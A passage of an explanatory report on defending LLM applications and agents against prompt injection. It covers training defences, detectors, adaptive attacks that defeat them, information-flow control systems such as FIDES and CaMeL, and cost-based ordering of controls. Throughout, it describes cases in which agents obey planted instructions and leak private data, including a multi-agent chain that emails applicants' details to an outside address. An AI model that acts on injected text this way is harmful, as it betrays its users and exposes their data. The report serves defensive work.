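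Two other training methods come from academic research. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate parts of a fixed format and trains the model to follow only the instructions part. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of responses to the same contaminated prompt, making the response that does the user's task more likely and the one that follows the injected instruction less likely.

All three methods change how the model tends to behave but add no mechanism to enforce that behaviour. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of the instruction hierarchy on GPT-4o-mini, an older model. Existing attacks, not adapted to the defence, scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks, where 1 means every attack succeeded.

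### Detectors that look for instructions

A detector is a separate program that checks the model's input or output and flags likely injections. Most detectors are language models trained on examples of clean and hostile text.

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, built a simpler one. They ran 20,000 texts through a small open model, half of them with an inserted instruction, and recorded the model's internal activity at the last token. A basic classifier then learned to separate the two groups, much as Ye and colleagues' classifier learned to recognise roles. The team compared PIShield with eight other detectors. These are the average error rates for five of the nine:

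| Detector | Clean texts flagged, % | Attacks missed, % |
|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| PIGuard | 0.7 | 70.2 |
| Protect AI | 10.1 | 75.9 |
| DataSentinel | 33.6 | 10.4 |
| PromptGuard | 40.3 | 8.7 |

PIShield's developers designed these tests, so its lead needs independent confirmation. In the other four rows, the detectors that catch most attacks also flag a third or more of the clean texts, which is a familiar trade-off.

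Even PIShield's rates would produce mostly false alarms in an ordinary mailbox. If the company receives 100,000 emails a month and 10 are hostile, the detector would catch about 10 of them and flag about 500 harmless emails, so only 1 alarm in 51 would be real. PromptGuard's rates would produce 40,000 false alarms.

Detectors could raise more false alarms in real use than in these tests, where the clean texts mostly contained no instructions. Colleagues constantly email each other harmless instructions, such as requests to send a file or book a room, and a detector that looks for instructions will find those too.

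### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops a fixed list of attacks may fail against an attacker who has studied it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who had studied them. Some of the defences protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its own safety rules. The 12 included StruQ, four detectors, and Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign.

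The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, ran each attack as a loop in which they proposed a text, tried it against the defended model, scored the result and used the score to improve the next text. Depending on the defence, they used calculations on the model's internals, reinforcement learning, or a search in which a language model suggested changes. They also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers.

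Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the 12 defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. The success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 2 per cent with a standard set of attacks to 96 per cent with the adaptive ones. On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, and the human contestants collectively found a successful attack for every scenario.

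The researchers assumed attackers with ample computing power, and the search against detectors received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, so these rates don't predict what a stranger with an email account could do. Such a stranger gets no score, although someone who buys the same product could practise on it. The rates do show that a near-zero result on a fixed test is poor evidence of safety. PIShield's inventors report that it withstood adaptive attacks, but they ran those tests themselves, and it wasn't among the 12.

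Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. Many of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages were crude enough for detectors to stop.

### Why a low success rate is not a boundary

Model makers now report how often injections succeed when the attacker can try more than once. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, under attack from an automated tool that adapts to the model's responses. The last column shows what the rate would be if every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance:

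| Attempts allowed | Reported success, % | If attempts were independent, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 33.6 | 38.2 |
| 100 | 63.0 | 99.2 |

The model did better over 100 attempts than it would have if the attempts were independent, probably because some test scenarios were much harder to attack than others. Even so, a persistent attacker was likely to succeed, although the success rate for a single attempt looks low.

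An average can also hide an attack that works every time, as Khan's fake error message did in his tests on the same model.

Prompt injection may succeed less often against newer models, but an attacker can make up for that with more attempts. A parameterised query is a boundary because it handles every input the same way, so repeated attempts don't help the attacker. Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement among specialists that they can contain prompt injection but not solve it.

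### Three abilities that are dangerous together

The first step in containing an injection is to limit what the application can do. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. If an application lacks any one of them, the attacker can't complete the theft.

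Copilot had all three when Aim Security attacked it with EchoLeak. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found the same combination, and notes that vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data could leave. That works for one product, but a user who connects several tools can recombine the three abilities, since one tool might read private files while another opens web pages.

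Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant, which could give up any one of them:

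| Property removed | How the assistant would work | What the user would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads only email from trusted senders | Help with email from anyone new |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment without real data | Nearly all its usefulness |
| Free action | It sends email only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Some speed |

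Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers any change the agent makes, as well as outside communication. In Costello's attack on ServiceNow, for example, the agent copied a restricted ticket into another ticket on the same system. A developer who looked only for outside connections might have missed this.

The rule depends on the developer knowing what the agent can reach. Cline's issue-reading agent had few rights over the repository, so a developer making a quick count might have found only two of the properties. But the cache it shared with the publishing job gave it a route to a sensitive system.

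### Labels that follow the data

Removing a whole ability is a blunt measure. The assistant could keep all three if a reliable program tracked which texts had influenced each action and checked the action before allowing it. Information-flow control, a long-established idea in computer security, works this way. Software attaches labels to data, copies them to everything made from that data, and checks them before any consequential action.

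Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied this to language models in a Microsoft research system called FIDES. One label records who may read a piece of data and another records who could have written it. When the software combines two pieces x and y, the result has

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(x, y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y).

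When pieces of data are combined, the group of readers can only shrink and the group of writers can only grow. In the simplest version, the label for writers is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and one untrusted piece makes the combination untrusted.

A fixed program outside the model then applies two rules. The assistant may take a consequential action only if the decision is based on trusted text, and it may send data only to people allowed to read that data.

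Suppose the invented company lets its assistant open files and send email. An HR employee asks it to summarise the morning's messages and send the summary to her manager. One message comes from a stranger and contains an instruction to send the salary file to an outside address. If one model reads everything, the steps are:

| Step | Labels on what the model has read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The employee makes her request | Trusted | No action yet |
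| The assistant opens the messages | Untrusted, because a stranger wrote one of them | Permitted |
| The model obeys the stranger and opens the salary file | Untrusted, and readable only by HR staff | Permitted, because nothing leaves the company |
| The model asks to send the file to the outside address | The same | Blocked |

The last step breaks both rules, because the stranger's text influenced the decision and the outside address isn't among the file's permitted readers. The file stays where it is, even though the model followed the attacker's instructions completely. The email's persuasiveness makes no difference, because the checking program checks only the labels.

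However, the first rule also blocks the employee's own request. By the time the model is ready to send the summary to her manager, it has read the stranger's message, so any decision it makes now counts as untrusted.

### Keeping the planner away from the text

FIDES avoids much of this problem by splitting the work between two models, an idea that Willison proposed in 2023. One model, the planner, chooses the tools. The other reads untrusted text but has no tools. The employee's request then takes a different course:

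1. The planner asks for the morning's messages. The software stores the untrusted text under a name and shows the planner only that name.
2. The planner asks the second model to summarise whatever is stored there. The software stores the summary under a second name.
3. The planner asks the software to send the stored summary to the manager.

The stranger's instruction reaches only the second model, which can't open a file or send an email. The planner chose the action and the recipient from the employee's request alone, so the first rule permits the email. The second rule might still block it if the manager wasn't among the original readers of the messages. Costa and colleagues point out that a developer can enforce the first rule alone, on the assumption that a trusted request to share something is deliberate.

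Some tasks require the planner to use information from the text. If the employee asks for a calendar entry whenever somebody proposes a meeting, the planner's next step depends on whether anybody has. FIDES can restrict the second model's reply to "yes" or "no". An attacker could still force the wrong answer, but can't use the reply to send the planner a new instruction.

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind and its collaborators introduced in 2025, separates the two models more strictly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the planner reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a Python program before the system reads any untrusted data. A separate component runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against the policy. Hostile text can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't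 add a step, so an email can't make the assistant open the salary file if the plan has no step that opens it.

These guarantees depend on correct labels. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into her own message, the software will treat it as hers. The guarantees also cover direct copying better than indirect leaks. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe a program that requests a web page as many times as a secret number specifies. The program never sends the number, but the site's owner can learn it by counting the visits. FIDES deliberately does not cover such leaks, because Costa and colleagues found that a stricter rule would essentially ban any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

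### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks. Without a policy, an ordinary agent using GPT-4o carried out 152 injections. With the policy on, neither the ordinary agent nor FIDES carried out any. The policy therefore supplied the security, and the split between two models reduced the cost in usefulness. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each version completed when nobody was attacking:

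| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent with policy | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75 | 37 | 59 |
| Travel | 70 | 73 | 41 |
| Banking | 99 | 38 | 53 |
| Slack | 93 | 20 | 48 |
| Average of the four | 84 | 42 | 50 |

The paper's summary emphasises that FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent under the same policy. Most companies would start with an unprotected agent, and compared with that, the average share of tasks completed fell from 84 to 50 per cent. Much of the loss is intentional. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing the names of stored texts, and a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41 to 68 per cent.

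CaMeL seems to reduce task completion by less. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens. Tallam and Miller give a completion rate of 67 per cent, and neither paper explains the difference. The results for CaMeL and FIDES come from different models, so they don't show which design is better.

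Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested these systems mainly on fixed lists of attacks, the same method that made the earlier defences look strong. They ran an adaptive test on a related system, Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permitted actions. With a small open model, Progent reduced successful attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack written with knowledge of the defence did no better, succeeding 2.6 per cent of the time. The result is encouraging, but it rests on one weak model and one handwritten attack. An attacker also faces a harder problem here than with a detector, because even after persuading the model, the attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules allow.

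### When one agent instructs another

Developers increasingly divide work among several agents, which can undo the protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL. A coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, had it summarised, and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted in the database an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

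The database agent and the coordinator both treated the planted text as untrusted data, and neither changed its plan. But the coordinator included the summary in its message to the notification agent, which treated the coordinator as its user, trusted the whole message, and sent the Slack message and the email. Every agent followed its own rules, but the text was no longer labelled as untrusted when the coordinator passed it on.

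Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' solution, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. On an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the gap between agents, so the 0.2 per cent result is little guide to how often an attacker who targets that gap would succeed. Multi-CaMeL made the agents less useful, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

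Two other papers extend CaMeL. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts it to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Before any model sees the screen, the planner writes a program with branches for different situations. The run stops if a separate check finds signs of an attack. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before it runs.

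*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* proposes a similar check inside the database. New text from users and agents starts out marked unsafe, and the database drops any result that draws on a marked row until a person or program clears that row. The paper's early tests measured speed but not resistance to attack.

### Smaller rights and closed exits

A company that can't rebuild its assistant around labels can still use older security measures such as least privilege, which means giving a program only the rights its task requires. An assistant that only summarises email, for example, needs no tool for sending it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it may take there. Least privilege would have limited the damage at Cline, where the credentials for publishing a test version also worked for the main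 version.

Sandboxing runs a program in an isolated environment, where it can reach only selected files and machines. It suits agents that execute code, but it doesn't stop an attacker from misusing something the sandbox permits. In Tallam and Miller's example, the sandbox lets an agent send email, so an injected instruction can make the agent email out private data.

Blocking active links and images removes the route that EchoLeak and ForcedLeak used to send data out. A list of approved websites is not enough, since both attacks had a way around one. Meta suggests a stricter rule, under which the agent visits only addresses supplied by trusted sources and never one it has composed itself. This rule would have blocked both attacks even on an approved site, because the model had written the address that contained the secret.

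When a task needs an action that the rules forbid, the software usually asks a person to approve it. If the employee asks the assistant to send a contract to the address in a supplier's latest email, a strict policy will block the message because the address comes from untrusted text. The software can then show her the address and the attachment and ask whether to send the message, since she may be the only person who knows whether the address is right.

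Approval works badly if people see too many requests. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* warns of fatigue and of a shortage of people qualified to judge, and Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. The company could let harmless actions through automatically and ask only about those that are hard to reverse or have effects outside the company. Even then, the employee can judge only what the request shows her. "Send the summary to your manager?" will look fine even if a hostile email has changed the summary.

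### A false answer needs no forbidden action

Controls on actions don't protect the content of an answer. In FIDES, the second model still reads the hostile email, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the email could make it return an empty summary. A developer can require trusted content as well as a trusted decision, but then the assistant couldn't send a summary of any stranger's email. Costa and colleagues also leave out of their injection count any attack that changed an output's wording without altering the agent's actions or leaking anything, so their count of zero doesn't mean that every answer was true. Meta likewise excludes misinformation in an agent's replies from the Rule of Two.

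A false statement in a trusted document is harder still to defend against. Suppose one of the three handbook editors changes the parental leave entitlement from 26 weeks to 16. The handbook's label is still correct, because an authorised editor wrote the text. When the assistant tells an employee that she has 16 weeks, it obeys no hidden instruction and sends nothing outside the company. If she then asks it to file her leave request, the policy will permit that too, because the decision is based only on trusted text.

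## Which defences should come first?

None of these defences covers every attack on the invented company's assistant, and using all of them would cost money and remove features that employees want. The company therefore has to choose an order, which it can do by comparing paths. A path runs from someone who can put text in the prompt to something damaging that the application can reveal or do.

1. List every source that feeds the prompt, including memory and tool outputs.
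2. Trace each source's reachable writers, following copied text back to where it started.
3. List what the application can read and do for each kind of user.
4. Find the paths that lead from writers the company has little reason to trust to valuable documents or consequential actions.
5. Estimate the yearly loss on each path, choose the control that prevents the most loss for its cost, and then estimate again.

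The third step is easy to get wrong because an application can affect systems it has no direct permission to change. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security company's commentary on an industry list of risks, suggests asking whether each component can call tools, whether it keeps anything between sessions, and what it can write to, including what is downstream of that. Asking the last question might have led Cline's developers to notice the cache that their issue-reading agent shared with the publishing job.

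### Two paths through the company's assistant

Suppose the assistant searches the handbook, the staff wiki and employees' inboxes, and can open files and send email. On one path, a stranger emails an employee and the assistant sends confidential files to the stranger. On another, an employee plants a false wiki page, much as Eve planted her sales report, and an executive makes an expensive decision because of it. For each path,

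expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance of retrieval × chance of success once read × loss per success.

All the figures in this example are invented:

| Path | Attempts per year | Chance of retrieval | Chance of success once read | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's email | 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Employee's wiki page | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $22,500 |

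The 0.1 means one attempt every ten years. A single attempt by an employee has an expected loss of $225,000, compared with $1,000 for one email. The email path still comes first because strangers make 1,000 times as many attempts. If the company disconnects the inboxes, that path disappears and the insider comes first, even though the insider risk hasn't changed.

### Loss prevented per dollar

The path with the largest expected loss isn't always the best one to cut, because cutting it may cost more than it saves. The company can compare controls by

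value = (expected loss without the control − expected loss with it) ÷ yearly cost of the control.

The cost should include the time that employees lose when the assistant does less for them. These figures are also invented:

| Control | Loss prevented per year | Yearly cost | Prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing checks: a person approves messages to new outside addresses, and software blocks links and images in replies | $90,000 (90% of the email path) | $20,000 | 4.50 |
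| Search external email separately from internal files | $70,000 (70% of the email path) | $50,000 | 1.40 |
| Use only approved wiki pages for questions about sales and finance | $18,000 (80% of the wiki path) | $15,000 | 1.20 |
| Disconnect the inboxes | $100,000 (all of the email path) | $400,000 | 0.25 |

Disconnecting the inboxes prevents the most loss in total but the least per dollar spent. The company would start with the outgoing checks, which reduce losses through email to $10,000 a year. It then has to recalculate rather than continue down the table, because a separate search for external email would now prevent only 70 per cent of that $10,000, or $7,000, at a cost of $50,000. The approved wiki pages still prevent $18,000 for $15,000, so they come second.

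### What 100 emails add up to

Each email in the example has a 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

The company would therefore expect to lose files in about two years out of five. The average number of thefts per year is higher, at 0.5, because some years would have more than one. If a second theft in the same year did no further damage, the expected loss would fall from $100,000 to about $79,000, which is still more than the expected loss from the insider.

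Real attempts are rarely independent, though. The 39 per cent estimate is too high if the emails are copies of one message, because copies tend to fail together, and it can be far too low if the attacker adapts. Suppose the first 50 emails go as before, while the attacker practises on a purchased copy of the same product and finds a wording that works 20 per cent of the time once read. If the other 50 emails use that wording, the chance of at least one success over the year rises from 39 to 99.6 per cent. The original 1 per cent applied only to the attacks tried up to that point. Nasr and colleagues found even larger jumps when they adapted their attacks to published defences.

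### The order for three deployments

Three common kinds of application lead to different orders. These follow from the paths in each, and no experiment has compared them.

| Deployment | Who can reach the prompt | First | Next | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot with a curated corpus | Anyone can type; a few editors can plant text | Check the user's rights in code before every lookup | Separate users' memories; limit spending | Review changes to the corpus; filter typed attacks |
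| Internal assistant over staff documents | Employees | Correct the read permissions | Use approved sources for costly questions; show authors | Filter retrieved passages |
| Agent that reads email or the web and can act | Everyone | Remove unnecessary tools and rights; close routes out | Require approval for actions that are hard to reverse; keep the planner away from untrusted text | Detectors |

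**The public chatbot.** Strangers can't add text to a curated corpus, so the serious attack paths start with typed input and lead to whatever the chatbot can access but its user can't. If the code checks that an order belongs to the customer who asks about it, rewording the request doesn't help an attacker. A chatbot with no tools and no private data has already completed this step, and its owner should then consider cost. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, quoted by the software security company ReversingLabs, warns that one request can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, so he recommends a budget for each user as well as rate limits.

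For the **internal assistant**, read permissions come first because an honest question can expose a confidential file. Every question an employee asks could cause such a leak, and employees ask far more questions than there could plausibly be attacks. Defences against false pages come next. The software should list an answer's sources itself, because planted text can make the model omit them, as Eve's did. If the wiki also receives copies of customers' emails, outsiders can get text into the prompt too, and the company should reconsider the order.

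When an agent can act and the company can't choose who writes what it reads, the company should first limit what the agent can do. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide from a security testing company, gives the example of an email summariser that can also send messages. Besides the unnecessary ability to send, it points out two possible faults. If the tool runs with its own rights instead of the user's, an attacker may be able to send email as anyone in the company. The tool may also send without asking, which gives the user no chance to stop it. The company can fix each fault separately, and it loses almost nothing by removing the ability to send if nobody needs it.

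### A ranking based on votes and incidents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit organisation that publishes free security guidance. Its lists have no legal force, but Respan (2026), which sells testing software, notes that auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline. In August 2026, OWASP (2026) again ranked prompt injection first in a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications.

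Earlier editions relied on the judgement of practitioners. For this one, according to ReversingLabs, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI. Automatic classifiers identified 6,639 with enough detail to sort into categories. The practitioners' vote has a weight of three quarters and the incident record a quarter. If both use the same scale,

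score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents,

so a risk's lead in the incident record has to be three times as large as another's lead in the vote to cancel it out. The table gives the four entries for which the comparison is most informative.

| Risk | Practitioners' vote | Incident record | Rank in 2026 | Rank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 | 1 |
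| Sensitive information disclosure | Near the top | Agrees with the vote | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency (more tools, rights or freedom than the job needs) | High | Agrees with the vote | 3 | 6 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 7 | 9 |

The project's leaders gave the vote more weight because one noisy year of incident data could otherwise overrule the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. Practitioners may also know of attacks that their employers never made public. But a vote partly measures what people already worry about. The clearest sign of this is misinformation, which in the list covers any credible but wrong output. Voters ranked it far lower than it ranked in the incident record. Mend.io infers that security staff think mainly about attackers, and that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. The incident record supports only part of this, because it shows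 how often failures happen but not how much they cost.

Incident data can correct such habits. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the ranking. The result is also more convincing when the data and the vote agree, as they do on excessive agency. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity concludes from this agreement that companies should start by limiting what a fooled agent can reach.

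The data are limited because a vulnerability database records flaws, whether or not anybody has exploited them. EchoLeak has an entry although nobody has confirmed a victim, while an employee's false wiki page would probably never get an entry. The categories also overlap. EchoLeak began with a prompt injection and ended with the disclosure of sensitive information, so assigning it only one category could leave the injection out of the count.

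### Why are there so few recorded injections?

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". In a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it argues that teams fight injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count can't confirm it, because

recorded incidents = attempts × chance of success × chance that somebody notices and reports the attack.

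Suppose a database lists ten successful injections. There may have been 10,000 attempts, of which one in 1,000 succeeded, with every success reported. Or there may have been 1,000, of which one in ten succeeded, with only a tenth of the successes reported. The defences work well in the first case. In the second, 90 victims either don't know about the attack or haven't told anyone.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from another security company, takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working. Citadelo writes that exploitation in production is increasingly rare. A low count doesn't establish either claim. Some injections, such as EchoLeak, are hard for their victims to notice, and a single total can't show a trend.

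### Does the list support the procedure?

OWASP's ranking and the expected-loss procedure appear to disagree about where to start. A company that followed the ranking in order would start with prompt injection, perhaps by trying to make its model more resistant to it. Prompt injection is how an attacker gets in, so resistance to it affects the chance of success in the expected-loss formula. Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency describe what the attacker can do next, so they mostly affect the size of the loss.

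OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually fool the model and to restrict what it can then do. Citadelo explains that filtering input remains useful but becomes a lower priority. This matches the order of defences for an agent that reads email. It is less helpful for the public chatbot if it has no tools, since excessive agency hardly applies to it. OWASP also distinguishes a model that is one component of an application from a model that acts through tools and memory, and it covers the second in a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications.

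Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objects to the emphasis on restrictions. He told ReversingLabs that an agent's behaviour is new each time it runs, so nobody can approve it in advance, and that a system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own faults. He would invest in detecting failures quickly and learning from them. That approach makes sense for an agent that edits drafts, because someone can restore the previous version, but not for the salary file, which the company can't retrieve once a stranger has it. A developer can also withhold an agent's permission to send email without predicting everything it might do.

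The misinformation result does reveal a gap in the procedure, which so far counts only losses from attacks. The company can add a path with no attacker on it. Suppose employees ask 200,000 questions a year, the assistant gets 0.5 per cent wrong, employees act on one in every 100 wrong answers, and each mistake costs $1,000. The expected loss is

200,000 × 0.005 × 0.01 × $1,000 = $10,000 a year,

which, on these invented figures, is as much as the email path after the outgoing checks. Some controls reduce both kinds of loss. If the assistant answers questions about leave only from the handbook, it avoids an employee's planted page and also a colleague's honest but outdated one. A calculation that covers only attacks would undervalue that control.

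### Choices that survive bad estimates

In the example, the email path's expected loss is about 4.4 times the wiki path's, so a larger error in a single figure could reverse their order. If insiders attacked once every two years instead of once every ten, the wiki path would cost $112,500 a year and would come first. Errors in several figures multiply, so if each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low, the result could be off by a factor of 81 in either direction.

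The company can measure one of the factors itself by putting harmless test texts in a copy of its corpus and counting how often ordinary questions retrieve them. It can also test how likely an attack is to succeed, but only for the attacks it thinks to try. Its logs may show crude attempts but miss careful ones, and it has no public counts of insider attacks to draw on.

It can still check which decisions change when an estimate is badly wrong. Here the chance that an email succeeds once read varies by a factor of 100, while the other invented figures stay the same:

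| Chance of success once read | Expected yearly loss from email | Loss prevented per dollar by outgoing checks | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | 0.45 | Approved wiki pages |
| 1% | $100,000 | 4.50 | Outgoing checks |
| 10% | $1,000,000 | 45.00 | Outgoing checks |

A company that can't tell which row it is in should adopt the outgoing checks, because adopting them unnecessarily wastes far less than going without them could lose. If the true chance is 0.1 per cent, the company spends $20,000 a year on the checks to prevent $9,000 of losses, wasting $11,000. If the true chance is 10 per cent, a company without the checks loses $900,000 a year that it could have prevented for $20,000.

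A detector would be a less reliable first choice than the outgoing checks, even if it prevented more loss per dollar in tests. Suppose one costs $10,000 a year and prevents 60 per cent of the email losses in a test with known attacks. It would prevent $6 of loss per dollar, more than any control in the earlier table. If attackers adapted and the share fell to 10 per cent, it would prevent only $1 of loss per dollar. The outgoing checks depend much less on how attackers word their emails, because they are based on where a message is going.

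Removing access that nobody uses is an even safer choice. If employees would lose only $500 worth of convenience without a tool, it is worth removing whether it adds $5,000 or $500,000 to the company's expected losses. Closing a route out also protects against customers, employees and strangers at once, so the company doesn't have to predict which of them will try to use it.

The choice of a second control is less stable. After the outgoing checks, approved wiki pages come next if the chance of success is 1 per cent, but a separate search for external email does if it is 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, the wiki control prevents $1.20 of loss per dollar spent and the email control $1.40, so the company would lose little by choosing the wrong one and could reconsider once it had its own figures.
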